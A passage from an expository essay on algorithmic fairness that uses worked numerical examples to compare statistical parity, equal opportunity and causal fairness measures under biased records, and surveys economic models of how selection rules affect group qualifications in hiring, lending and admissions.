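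A simulation then gave women in the poor region their first screening at the ages typical of the rich region. For every 10,000 screenings, the number done by the time cancer developed rose from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. The simulation assumed that women continued with reliable screening afterwards. It estimated the benefit of closing the gap in screening ages, but didn't test whether better buses or nearer clinics would close it.

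Tang and colleagues propose a parity measure of their own, "Social Determinant Parity", which would compare outcomes between areas with different levels of deprivation and follow them over time. Like statistical parity, it would show that a gap exists, but finding the cause would take further research.

### Which links are unjust

Even a complete and accurate causal diagram would not show which of its arrows are unjust. Suppose three people agree on every causal fact about Berkeley. One thinks women freely chose the crowded departments, so nothing needs correcting. Another thinks their schools steered them there and wants to reform the schools. The third thinks the university should create more places in the subjects women choose. They would disagree about which causal paths to permit, and more data about causes would not settle the disagreement.

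People also disagree about the causal diagram. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows that two observers with different causal models can apply the same fairness measure to the same decision and reach different verdicts. This can happen even with statistical parity if the observers use their models to work out the probabilities.

Moral assumptions can also enter a model through its labels. Tang and colleagues measure structural injustice by the difference in preparation between the rich and poor regions. That is reasonable to the extent that the difference comes from unequal school funding. But the equations would be the same if some of it came from differences in bedtime reading, which many people do not consider unjust.

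## Theorems about decisions based on biased records

Suppose everyone agrees that two groups are equally qualified and that only the records are wrong. A model trained on those records will learn their errors, so a fairness constraint might make it more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when this happens.

A model learns from past cases, each of which pairs a person's file with a label, "qualified" or "unqualified". Blum and Stangl assume that the cases from the advantaged group, A, are sound, while those from group B suffer from one or both of these forms of measurement bias:

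- Under-representation: some qualified members of B are missing from the data. Each one stays in with probability β.
- Labelling bias: some qualified members of B carry the label "unqualified". Each of their labels flips with probability ν.

Files don't perfectly predict who is qualified, so even the best possible rule misjudges some share of people, η. Blum and Stangl assume that η is the same in both groups and that the faults affect B's qualified members at random, regardless of what their files contain.

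### A worked case

An example uses 800 past borrowers, 600 in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group has a strong file and half a weak one. Of those with strong files, 80% are qualified (able to repay), compared with 20% of those with weak files. The best rule is to approve the strong files in both groups, which gives 160 mistakes (η = 0.2). Half of B's qualified members are then mislabeled as unqualified.

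| Group B's files | Actually qualified | Labelled qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 80 | 40 |
| 100 weak | 20 | 10 |

A model that minimises mistakes on these labels will reject all of group B, because most of B's strong files now have an unfavourable label. Measured against the labels, the model makes 170 mistakes and the best rule makes 190, but in reality the model makes 220 and the best rule makes 160.

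Equal opportunity, the half of the equal-error-rates measure that concerns qualified people, prevents this. It requires the model to select the same share of the qualified in each group, so a model that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, making 350 apparent mistakes. The best rule meets this requirement because it selects 240 of the 300 people labelled qualified in A and 40 of the 50 in B, or 80% of each. No other rule that meets it makes fewer apparent mistakes.

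Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity leads to the best rule whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is B's share of the population. The first term is the pull of A's sound data, and the second is the pull of B's data, which may be in the wrong direction. The left side is 0.4 in the example. If B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the condition holds for any amount of either bias. If it fails, the model does best on the faulty data by rejecting everyone. A further condition matters only when unqualified members of B can also go missing.

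Also requiring equal error rates for unqualified people would be a mistake here, because it would exclude the best rule, which approves 20% of the people labeled unqualified in A and 40% in B.

### Statistical parity and reweighting

Statistical parity also works in this example. Wrong labels do not change anyone's file, so the best rule still selects half of each group, and parity prevents the model from rejecting only B. Blum and Stangl say parity fails under labelling bias, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a condition for parity that matches the one for equal opportunity when only the labels are wrong.

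Parity does fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose all the labels are right but half of B's qualified members have dropped out, leaving 60 strong files and 90 weak ones. The best rule now selects 40% of B in the data and 50% of A. To satisfy parity with the fewest errors on the recorded data, the model would also approve 15 of B's weak files. Among future applicants, it would then select about 58% of B, compared with 50% of A. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because the best rule still selects 80% of the recorded qualified people in each group.

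Sharma and Deshpande's theorem is also meant to cover people missing from the training data, but their proof assumes that who is missing doesn't affect selection rates. That assumption would hold if the bank checked parity among all its applicants instead of in the training data. The bank could do this because checking parity requires no labels.

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which makes some cases count for more in training. With the wrong labels in the worked case, each favourable label in B would count three times. B would then have 150 favourable and 150 unfavourable labels, the same proportions as A. B's strong files would have 120 favourable and 60 unfavourable labels, so the model would approve them.

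Reweighting can fail when both biases occur together. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified and the files identify them perfectly. Group B has 240 members, 60 of them qualified. If two thirds of its unqualified members are missing from the data and half of its qualified members are mislabelled, 30 of the remaining 120 people have a favourable label. That is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But qualified people in B have as many unfavourable labels as favourable ones, so approving them doesn't reduce the model's error on the recorded labels. Equal opportunity still leads to the best rule.

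All these results depend on the groups being equally qualified. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings, such as crimes that groups commit at similar rates but police record at very different rates. If schooling had left 50% of A and 30% of B qualified, as in the earlier example, parity would keep the model from using the most accurate rule even with perfect records. Equal opportunity would generally do the same, unless the files perfectly identified who was qualified.

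The assumption that faults occur at random also matters. If clerks mislabel mainly people from one neighbourhood, the remaining favourable labels no longer represent B's qualified members. Sharma and Deshpande themselves call such models of bias too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

### Which measures keep a model from widening a gap

In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) don't require the best rule, only one that prevents "disparity amplification", which occurs when the gap between groups is wider in a model's decisions than in people's qualifications. They look for a measure that prevents this without ruling out a perfect model, and find that the right measure depends on which of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions is true.

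| Measure | Groups equally qualified, record shows a false gap | Record accurate, groups unequally qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Prevents amplification and allows a perfect model | Prevents amplification but rules out a perfect model |
| Equal error rates | Can allow amplification | Prevents amplification and allows a perfect model |
| Equally qualified selections (calibration for a yes-or-no decision) | Can allow amplification | Can allow amplification |

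If a model has equal error rates across two groups, the gap in their selection rates can't exceed the gap in their qualification rates. For example, if it selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups, the selection gap is 70% of the qualification gap. This limit protects people only if the record correctly identifies who is qualified.

Calibration offers much weaker protection. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and a model selects 99% of A and 1% of B. The model can still be calibrated, with about 50% of those selected and 30% of those rejected being qualified in each group. The selection rates then differ by 98 percentage points, although the qualification rates differ by only 20.

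Yeom and Tschantz prove that parity limits a model's accuracy when the share of qualified people really does differ between two groups. The accuracy of a model that satisfies parity, averaged over the two groups, cannot exceed 100% minus half the difference between those shares. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the maximum is 90%.

Since neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, Yeom and Tschantz propose assuming, as a compromise, that a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The decision maker should then allow a gap in selection rates of at most α times the recorded gap. In the first worked example, the recorded gap was 24 points and the real gap was 20, so α was about 0.83. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high permits amplification. They leave the choice of α to social research and public debate. They also limit α to 1, although a record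 can understate a gap. For instance, if a record lists 90% of the qualified people in both groups, the recorded gap is a tenth smaller than the real one.

The theorem determines which measure to use once people agree about the facts and about what a fair gap would reflect. Someone who thinks decisions should reflect potential could substitute potential for qualification, and parity would then follow whenever the groups have equal potential. Yeom and Tschantz use these measures to find problems, but they decline to offer an algorithm for removing disparity amplification, which they say would be "treating the symptom rather than the cause".

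### Hiding group membership from the model

So far the model has been free to treat the groups differently. Anti-discrimination law often makes developers reluctant to allow this, so some techniques use sex or race during training but hide it from the model when it makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested one such technique on simulated hiring data.

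The experiment used 2,000 generated candidates. Past employers had hired only on work experience, of which men had about 11 years on average and women about five. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The technique brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by favouring long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have won under the old rule, and several long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

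Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, no selection rule is more accurate than separate cut-offs for each group. Once parity fixes how many people to take from each group, the most accurate choice is to take those most likely to be qualified in each.

Lipton and colleagues' study of graduate admissions, in which the same technique penalised women in male-dominated subfields, also tests the effect of labelling bias. The real admission rates of men and women were nearly equal, so they changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. A model trained on the altered labels selected women at 71% of the men's rate. The technique could raise this only to 78%, and five of the 43 applicants it newly rejected were women. Using separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to about 100%, and accuracy was less than 1% lower than with the technique.

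### Constraints that leave a college worse off on every goal

Some fairness constraints do harm even when the decision maker has good estimates of everyone's prospects. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college with limited places that wants both to have more of its students graduate and to have a more diverse class. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if there is another feasible policy that everyone who values both goals would prefer, however they weigh the two.

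Suppose the college admits a majority applicant with a 50% chance of graduating and rejects a minority applicant with a 60% chance. Swapping them would raise the expected graduation rate and increase diversity. To rule out all such swaps, the college must admit the applicants most likely to graduate within each group and set the minority cut-off no higher than the majority cut-off.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies of this kind almost never satisfy the common causal measures of fairness, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness. "Almost never" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a policy could satisfy these measures only if the applicants' characteristics lined up by coincidence. One prominent measure requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of their grades. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend these results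 in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* and conclude that colleges should weigh the trade-off between their goals directly instead of adopting a formal constraint.

Statistical parity does better than the causal measures in this example. If a college would otherwise admit the minority at a lower rate, it can reach parity by lowering that group's cut-off, and no swap would then advance both goals, though parity may still be the wrong compromise between them. It also requires separate cut-offs, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

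The proof also takes the estimates of each applicant's prospects as given. When the labels behind such estimates are biased, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, see "no easy solution" and do not expect formal constraints to provide one in general. They describe practitioners looking for a better label instead. For example, a court might predict arrests for violent crime, which are thought to be less affected by racial bias than arrests for minor drug offences.

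### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments with models trained on data with varying numbers of wrong labels and missing people. The results suggest that wrong labels harm fairness considerably more than missing people do, mainly because models trained on them miss more of the disadvantaged group's qualified members. This is somewhat encouraging for statistical parity, which can correct wrong labels under Blum and Stangl's assumptions but not missing people.

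How much parity reduces accuracy also depends on where the bias lies. In simulations with known biases, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that enforcing parity reduced accuracy only slightly when historical bias had affected one input feature, but considerably when it had affected another.

Constraints may not help in more complex tasks. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that mark out regions of an image, trained on outlines that were systematically wrong for one group. Fairness objectives did no better than ordinary training and sometimes levelled down, narrowing the gap by making results worse for the better-off group. The study also raises a complication that Blum and Stangl assume away. If a model cannot easily tell the groups apart, errors in one group's labels can spread to both, so comparing the groups may not reveal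 them.

Other papers address the labels themselves. *GFLC* (2025) presents a method for correcting labels whose error rates differ between groups. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proves which way of combining labels from many fallible annotators makes the fewest mistakes while keeping the groups' selection rates within a chosen margin of each other. Applying that rule exactly requires knowing how likely each combination of annotations is to be right.

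### What the decision maker must already know

Before choosing a constraint, a decision maker must know whether the groups are equally qualified, whether people are missing from the data or labels are wrong, and whether these errors occur at random. The data alone cannot answer these questions, just as they could not show whether the schooling diagram or the records diagram was correct.

Someone who does know these things can often correct the data instead. In the worked case, where the groups are equally qualified and only B's labels are wrong, B should have 100 favourable labels but has 50, so half of those labels were flipped to unfavourable. Reweighting needs no other information. A bank that isn't sure could investigate a sample of B's unfavourable labels and put the corrected labels straight into the training data.

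A constraint still has some advantages. Equal opportunity does not require an estimate of the size of the bias, and it can handle missing people and wrong labels together. Knowing that half the labels are wrong also doesn't reveal which half, and a company that only buys the data may have no way to find out. But no constraint on a bank's model corrects the file of a reliable borrower wrongly listed as a defaulter, and the next lender will see the same file.

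## Economic models of how selection rules change qualifications

The theorems about biased records treat each person's qualifications as fixed. But people often decide whether to study or train based on what they expect to gain from it, so a selection rule can change how many become qualified. Statistical parity would help remove the cause of the gap if equal selection rates encouraged a disadvantaged group to train, but would help keep the gap open if they discouraged training. Economists and computer scientists have built models that produce each outcome.

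### How a stereotype can confirm itself

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, imagine employers who fill a demanding, well-rewarded job from two groups of workers. The groups are equally able and face the same range of training costs. Each worker first decides whether to train. Employers then see the worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker has trained, so they use their beliefs about the group to interpret an ambiguous result.

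Let ω be the value of the job to a worker and c the cost of training. Someone who trains pays c and may get the job. Someone who does not train pays nothing and may get it anyway. Training is therefore worthwhile if

ω × [P(hired | trained) − P(hired | untrained)] ≥ c.

A worker's incentive to train depends on how much training improves the chance of being hired, rather than on how high that chance is. If employers hired everyone in a group, or no one, nobody in it would have a reason to train. The incentive is strongest at a hiring standard between these extremes, so lowering a standard can either encourage or discourage training.

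Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that has three possible results. In the following version of their example, the job is worth 70 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If training brings an expected gain of 49, 49% of workers will train. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains 2 from hiring a trained worker and loses 3 from hiring an untrained one. It will hire everyone who passes and no one who fails, so it only has to decide whether to hire workers with unclear results.

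Suppose employers hire every member of group A whose results are unclear. Trained workers are then certain to get the job, and untrained workers have a 20% chance. Training is worth 70 × 0.8 = 56, so 56% of the group trains. Out of 1,000 members, 168 trained and 88 untrained workers get unclear results. Hiring all of them gains employers 336 from the trained workers and loses 264 on the untrained ones, for a net gain of 72.

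Suppose the same employers reject members of group B whose results are unclear. Trained workers now have a 70% chance of being hired and untrained workers have none, so training is worth 49, and 49% of the group trains. Out of 1,000 members, 147 trained and 102 untrained workers get unclear results. Employers would gain 294 and lose 306 by hiring them, so rejecting them also serves the employers' interests.

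Employers hire 64.8% of group A and 34.3% of group B. Their beliefs about both groups are accurate, although the groups started out identical. Coate and Loury call the belief about B a negative stereotype and point out that it would be a mistake to attribute it to inherent limitations of the group. No single employer can end the stereotype, because workers do not know in advance which employer they will meet. Requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would end it, but Coate and Loury assume that a regulator cannot see everything an employer knows about an applicant. The regulator can see whom employers hire, which is enough to enforce statistical parity.

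### When parity ends the stereotype and when it sustains it

Under parity, employers have to hire the same share of both groups. If B makes up only 5% of workers, employers lose less by raising B's hiring rate to match A's 64.8% than by turning away members of A. Hiring every member of B who doesn't fail the test brings B's rate to only 59.2%, so employers must also hire about 14% of those who fail.

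These two changes affect incentives in opposite ways. The benefit of the doubt raises the value of training from 49 to 56. Hiring people who fail lowers it by 7.7, because untrained workers now have a 31% chance of getting the job. As a result, 48.3% of B trains instead of 49%. Employers must then hire more people who fail, which discourages training further. The decline stops when 44% of B trains and employers hire 21% of those who fail.

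| | Group A | Group B before parity | Group B under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who train | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Members who get the job | 64.8% | 34.3% | 64.8% |
| Trained workers among those hired | 86% | 100% | 68% |

Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that fewer members of B have trained, and they comply by holding B to a lower standard, which keeps the belief true. If the government lifted the requirement, employers would go back to rejecting unclear results from B, and B's selection rate would return to 34.3%. Equal treatment is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Even if employers came to believe that 56% of B had trained, a slight doubt would restart the decline.

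Parity works much better if the job is worth 50 to a worker instead of 70 and an employer gains 6 from a trained worker and loses 5 on an untrained one. Without parity, 40% of A and 35% of B train. Under parity, the benefit of the doubt raises the value of training for B by 5, and hiring some people who fail lowers it by only about 3. The share of B that trains rises to 36.9%. Employers profit from giving the benefit of the doubt whenever that share is above 35.7%, so they would now give it voluntarily. B's share then rises to 40%, and the stereotype disappears permanently.

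Coate and Loury's rough rule is that parity will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training would be a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest possible incentives. Training costs 50 on average in both examples, and the strongest incentive is worth 56 where parity fails and 40 where it works. Coate and Loury also prove that patronizing equilibria can occur with continuous test scores. This requires that B be a small enough minority and that, over some range of standards, lowering the standard discourages so much training that fewer members of the group get the job.

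A looser requirement can work where exact parity fails. Under the four-fifths rule, employers in the first example would have to hire only 51.8% of B. They could hire about 70% of the members with unclear results and no one who had failed. Training in B would rise to 53.9%, above the 50% at which employers profit from hiring every member with unclear results. Training would end up at 56% in both groups. Exact parity fails in this example because it demands equal hiring rates before the groups are equally trained, so employers can comply only by hiring people they know are unqualified.

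*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the model in a laboratory. The experiment easily reproduced the outcome in which parity ends the stereotype, but not the patronizing one, because subjects trained more than the theory predicts. The paper attributes the extra training to a "certainty effect", the tendency to place extra value on outcomes that are certain. This result is encouraging for parity, though a laboratory game may be a poor guide to how people decide about years of schooling.

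### Requiring parity only for entry-level jobs

In Coate and Loury's model, employers judge each worker only once. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, give workers a chance to prove themselves on the job. They divide the labour market into temporary entry-level jobs and permanent ones, and require statistical parity only for the entry-level jobs. Their model works as follows:

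1. Workers decide how much to invest in their education. Investment costs less for people with more ability and for members of groups with better reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently produced good results at work.
2. Entry-level employers see how much each worker has invested. Because they must hire the same share of each group, they set a lower bar for the group with higher costs.
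3. The workers they hire decide how hard to work. Qualified workers find it easier to make an effort, and effort makes good results more likely.
4. Employers in the permanent market hire people with consistently good individual records, whatever their group.
5. Good results improve the group's reputation, which makes education cheaper for the next generation.

Hu and Chen prove that the groups eventually reach the same reputation, after which employers would hire at equal rates without being required to. A single hiring standard for everyone may never achieve this, because it excludes more of the group with the worse reputation, so fewer of its members get the chance to improve that reputation.

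The proof depends on the gap shrinking at each step. Suppose 60% of one group's entry-level workers are qualified and 40% of the other's, and that qualified workers produce good results 80% of the time and unqualified workers 50%. The groups then produce good results 68% and 62% of the time, so a 20-point gap in qualifications leads to only a six-point gap in performance. The proof makes the strong assumption that this will produce a gap of at most six points in the next generation's qualifications. If a slightly worse reputation made education much more expensive, the gap could grow again, and parity at the entry level might not close it.

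The groups must also have the same distribution of ability, so that hiring equal shares brings in equally able people. Their costs must differ only because of reputation. If one group also had worse schools, its costs would stay higher even after its reputation recovered.

The patronizing equilibrium does not arise here, largely because employers can see what workers have invested. A lower bar still allows members of the disadvantaged group to invest less, but all workers must invest to get an entry-level job and perform well to keep a good one. Whether this applies to a real job depends on how much employers can learn about workers before and after hiring them.

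Hu and Chen also prove that, under certain conditions, equal entry-level hiring leaves no one worse off in the long run than a single bar would. Employers must want more skilled workers than they can find, so that additional skilled workers do not push down wages. The members of the advantaged group who lose entry-level places must also be people who would not have won permanent jobs anyway. But this comparison leaves out what those people lose by missing the temporary job. Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes may be unfair to individuals or groups while the market adjusts.

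### The outcome curve for lending

Lending can harm the people it selects more directly, since a default damages the borrower's credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine what a single round of lending does to a group's average credit score. In their simulations, they assume that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

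75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A loan therefore helps a borrower's score, on average, if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. But if the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan, it will profit, on average, only from borrowers whose chance of repayment is above 80%. Borrowers between the two thresholds would benefit from loans that the bank doesn't want to make.

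Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against its selection rate, assuming that the bank lends to the safest applicants first, and call the result an outcome curve. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 would repay with probability 90%, 20 with probability 75%, 20 with probability 60% and 40 with probability 40%.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Repayment chance of the last people added | Average change in the group's score |
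|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.3 |
| 80% | 40% | −0.8 |
| 100% | 40% | −12.8 |

Without parity, the bank lends to 20% of the group. If parity raises the rate to 40%, the group's average score rises more than it would have without parity, which Liu and colleagues call relative improvement. At about 61%, the average gain is the same as without parity. At 70%, the average score still rises, but by less than without parity, which is relative harm. Just below 79%, the average score does not change, and above that rate it falls, which they call active harm.

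The group's position on this curve under parity depends partly on its size. The bank picks the common selection rate that earns the most profit across both groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank would lose much more by changing the larger group's rate than the smaller group's, so the common rate stays close to what the larger group would have had without parity. Small minorities are therefore most at risk of getting too many loans, just as they are most at risk of a patronizing equilibrium.

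Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers and assuming that Black borrowers made up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score. Profit maximisation did not, and neither did equal opportunity, which approves the same share of people who would repay in each group. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered the average score. A bank facing such losses needs a repayment chance of about 91%, so it turns away many borrowers who would have benefited from a loan, and parity can help by approving some of them.

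Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint. Parity can't do this if the group's selection rate was the lower one to begin with. Equal opportunity also harms the group in some cases where parity helps it.

Measurement bias makes parity more attractive. If the bank systematically underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, so more of its members would benefit from an additional loan. But Liu and colleagues note that someone with a reliable model of outcomes does not need parity. A bank with such a model could choose the selection rate that improves the group's scores most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, it would lend to 40% of the group, regardless of the other group's rate.

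These results depend on the assumed changes in credit scores, and the main version of the model assumes that a rejected applicant loses nothing, although a family that cannot buy a house or start a business may lose a lot. The results also cover only one round. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated rounds on almost the same data and reports a different outcome, in which parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left everyone better off.

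### How people respond to selection over many rounds

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, use four probabilities for each group to describe how qualifications respond to selection. Each is the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round, given whether they are qualified now and whether the institution accepted them.

Zhang and colleagues describe two opposite effects that acceptance can have. In the "leg-up" effect, acceptance gives people resources or encouragement that help them become or stay qualified. In the "lack of motivation" effect, accepted people see less need to make an effort. Suppose the groups respond differently to decisions, but equally qualified people have similar records in both groups. Parity then narrows the long-run gap in qualifications if the leg-up effect dominates and widens it if the lack-of-motivation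 effect does. In either case, the disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.

The results change if the groups respond identically but their records differ. Zhang and colleagues consider a case in which unqualified members of one group tend to have lower scores than unqualified members of the other, and being accepted makes people more likely to be qualified later. If accepting a qualified person brings a large enough benefit, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualifications, while parity either narrows or reverses it. Parity can also create a gap between groups that would have become equally qualified without any constraint.

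Sometimes no selection rule will make the groups equal. Suppose acceptance helps everyone, but group A has better support outside the institution:

| Chance of being qualified in the next round | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified and rejected | 30% | 10% |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Qualified and rejected | 70% | 60% |
| Qualified and accepted | 90% | 70% |

In the long run, half of group A would still be qualified even if an institution always rejected everyone in it, while only 40% of group B would be qualified if the institution always accepted everyone. B would stay at 40% because 30% of its qualified members lose their qualification in each round and 20% of its unqualified members gain one, and both changes involve 12% of the group. The institution cannot close the remaining gap by changing whom it selects. It would have to change the probabilities of gaining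 or losing a qualification, for instance by helping rejected applicants prepare for another attempt.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions for a single equilibrium, raising any of the four probabilities always raises a group's long-run share of qualified people. This favours upstream interventions, because parity has no such guarantee. But a programme that raises the probabilities for both groups could still widen the gap between them. In simulations with credit scores, in which acceptance helped borrowers become or stay qualified, parity generally brought the groups closer together than equal opportunity did. The scores were real, but Zhang and colleagues chose the probabilities, so the simulations do not show which effect of acceptance dominates among actual borrowers.

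### Paying for qualifications directly

Coate and Loury compare parity with two government subsidies, one paid to employers for each member of B they hire and one paid to the members of B who get hired. Who receives the subsidy matters here because equal-pay laws prevent wages from adjusting. If wages could adjust, standard economics predicts that the two subsidies would have the same effect.

Paying workers increases the reward for training at any standard. In the example where parity fails, an extra payment of 2 would raise the value of the job to 72, so 50.4% of B would train even while employers rejected unclear results. Employers would then profit from accepting unclear results from B. The share who trained would rise to 57.6% and fall only to 56% after the payments ended. Such a small payment is enough only because 49% of B train without it, just short of the 50% that employers require.

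A small payment to employers would also work in this example. In the general model, however, it can lead employers to lower their standards so far that workers have less reason to train, as parity can. Coate and Loury therefore prefer to pay workers. They make an exception for a group that employers refuse to hire at all, because a bonus for getting hired is worthless to people who expect never to be hired. In that case, they write, parity "would seem to be the only way to make progress".

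That exception assumes that the government cannot subsidise training. Coate and Loury have in mind things that are difficult to monitor, such as how hard someone works at school. They say that if the government could observe training and subsidise it, it could easily end the stereotype. Governments can observe some of what goes into a qualification, such as enrolment and tuition fees.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend the model to groups whose qualifications show up differently in their records. Suppose an employer accepts 90% of the qualified members of A and 10% of the unqualified, but 60% and 20% in B. If the job is worth 100, training is worth 80 to a member of A and 40 to a member of B. Fewer members of B will train, and when the employer updates its hiring model to maximise profit,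 it may become even worse at recognising qualified members of B.

There are two ways to restore the incentive. The government could pay half of B's training costs, so that someone whose training costs 80 would pay only 40. Or the employer could learn to recognise qualified members of B as accurately as it recognises those of A. Better records would then both correct measurement bias and give people a reason to become qualified.

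Liu and colleagues find that subsidies raise the disadvantaged group's long-run share of qualified people, even when no model can identify qualified people perfectly. Separate selection rules for each group are less reliable. They work very well if each rule can perfectly identify the qualified people in its group, but otherwise they can keep a group that starts with few qualified members at a low level. Liu and colleagues also distinguish between subsidising real qualifications and subsidising ways to appear qualified. Helping pupils attend a better school changes what they can do, whereas paying for test preparation may change only their scores.

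Most of these models leave out what the intervention costs. *Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models how a planner can spend a budget. People start in different positions and move through a series of stages, such as schools and jobs, with certain probabilities. The planner pays to change those probabilities, either to maximise total welfare or to help people who start in the position with the worst prospects.

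These aims can conflict, as similar aims did in Bynum and colleagues' simulation of New York City schools. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equally many children. In the richer one, 60% of children reach a good high school, compared with 20% in the poorer one. Half the children who attend a good high school later get good jobs, compared with 10% of the others. The planner can afford only one of two programmes.

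| Programme | Good jobs, richer neighbourhood | Good jobs, poorer neighbourhood | Good jobs overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 18% | 26% |
| Raise the poorer neighbourhood's access to the good school to 40% | 34% | 26% | 30% |
| Raise the good school's success rate to 70% | 46% | 22% | 34% |

Improving the good school produces more good jobs, but widening access to it helps the poorer neighbourhood more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call the ratio of the best achievable total to the total under the fairer plan the "price of fairness", which is 34/30, or about 1.13, in this example. The model assumes that people move through the stages with fixed probabilities, so it cannot show whether they would try less hard if the next stage were easier to reach.

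### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The effect of a lower standard depends on who pays for training, and when. In Coate and Loury's model, workers pay before anyone hires them, so a lower standard can make the expense seem unnecessary. If an employer or university trains people after selecting them, a lower standard admits more people to the training, which is the leg-up effect. This is another reason to favour parity more for positions that include training than for jobs that people must do well from the first day.

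The models also differ in how quickly beliefs change. In the example where parity ends the stereotype, employers need to see only one better-trained cohort before they voluntarily give B the benefit of the doubt. If they take longer to notice, the requirement has to stay in place for longer. In Hu and Chen's model, a group's reputation reflects its performance over several past periods, so a longer memory delays the benefits of parity. Employers who think that B is inherently less capable may never reconsider. Yet faster learning makes the patronizing case worse. The share of B who train falls to 44% because employers keep adjusting their beliefs to the decline. If they went on believing that 49% had trained, the share would fall only to 48.3%.

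Whether training is equally accessible to both groups may matter most, because life's bias often makes it harder or more expensive for one of them. Coate and Loury show that in this case even a modest preference for the disadvantaged group can widen the gap in skills, although employers started with no stereotype. This happens when standards are already so low that lowering them further discourages training. If standards are high, the same preference narrows the gap.

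Unequal costs can also reverse the result in the example where parity worked. Suppose worse schools widen B's range of training costs from 0–100 to 0–125. Without parity, 28% of B trains. Parity lowers the share to about 26%, and employers would abandon equal hiring as soon as the law allowed. Reducing B's costs to A's level without requiring parity would raise the share to 35%, just short of the 35.7% at which employers start giving the benefit of the doubt. A slightly larger reduction would make parity unnecessary. Equalizing costs and requiring parity would raise the share to 40%, the same as in group A. The government could then lift the parity requirement, but it would have to keep B's costs down.

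## What happened where equal representation was required

In Coate and Loury's model, a temporary hiring requirement can leave a group less trained than before, while in Hu and Chen's it permanently closes the gap. Real-world evidence comes from three governments that required some form of equal representation and two companies that built it into their software.

These rules set a group's share of the people selected, which is not exactly statistical parity. They differ in what that share has to match.

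| Rule | Who is selected | Required share |
|---|---|---|
| Indian village councils, law of 1993 | Council leaders | A woman, in randomly selected councils |
| Norwegian company boards, law of 2003 | Directors | At least 40% of each gender |
| US federal contractors, order of 1965 | Employees | A "good faith" effort to match the local, qualified workforce |
| LinkedIn's search for recruiters, tested in 2018 | Candidates near the top of the results | The gender mix of everyone who matches the search |
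| Meta's housing advertisements, settlement of 2022 | Users who see the advertisement | The mix of users eligible to see it |

If a group's share of the people selected equals its share of the pool, its selection rate equals everyone else's. The last three rules therefore aim at statistical parity within a pool, and how much they require depends on who is counted in that pool. The Indian and Norwegian rules require a certain number of women regardless of how many apply.

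### Women leading village councils in India

The Indian law reserved the leadership of randomly chosen village councils for women. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this random selection to compare villages that had never had a reserved post with villages that had been assigned a woman leader for two election cycles. They analysed 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages.

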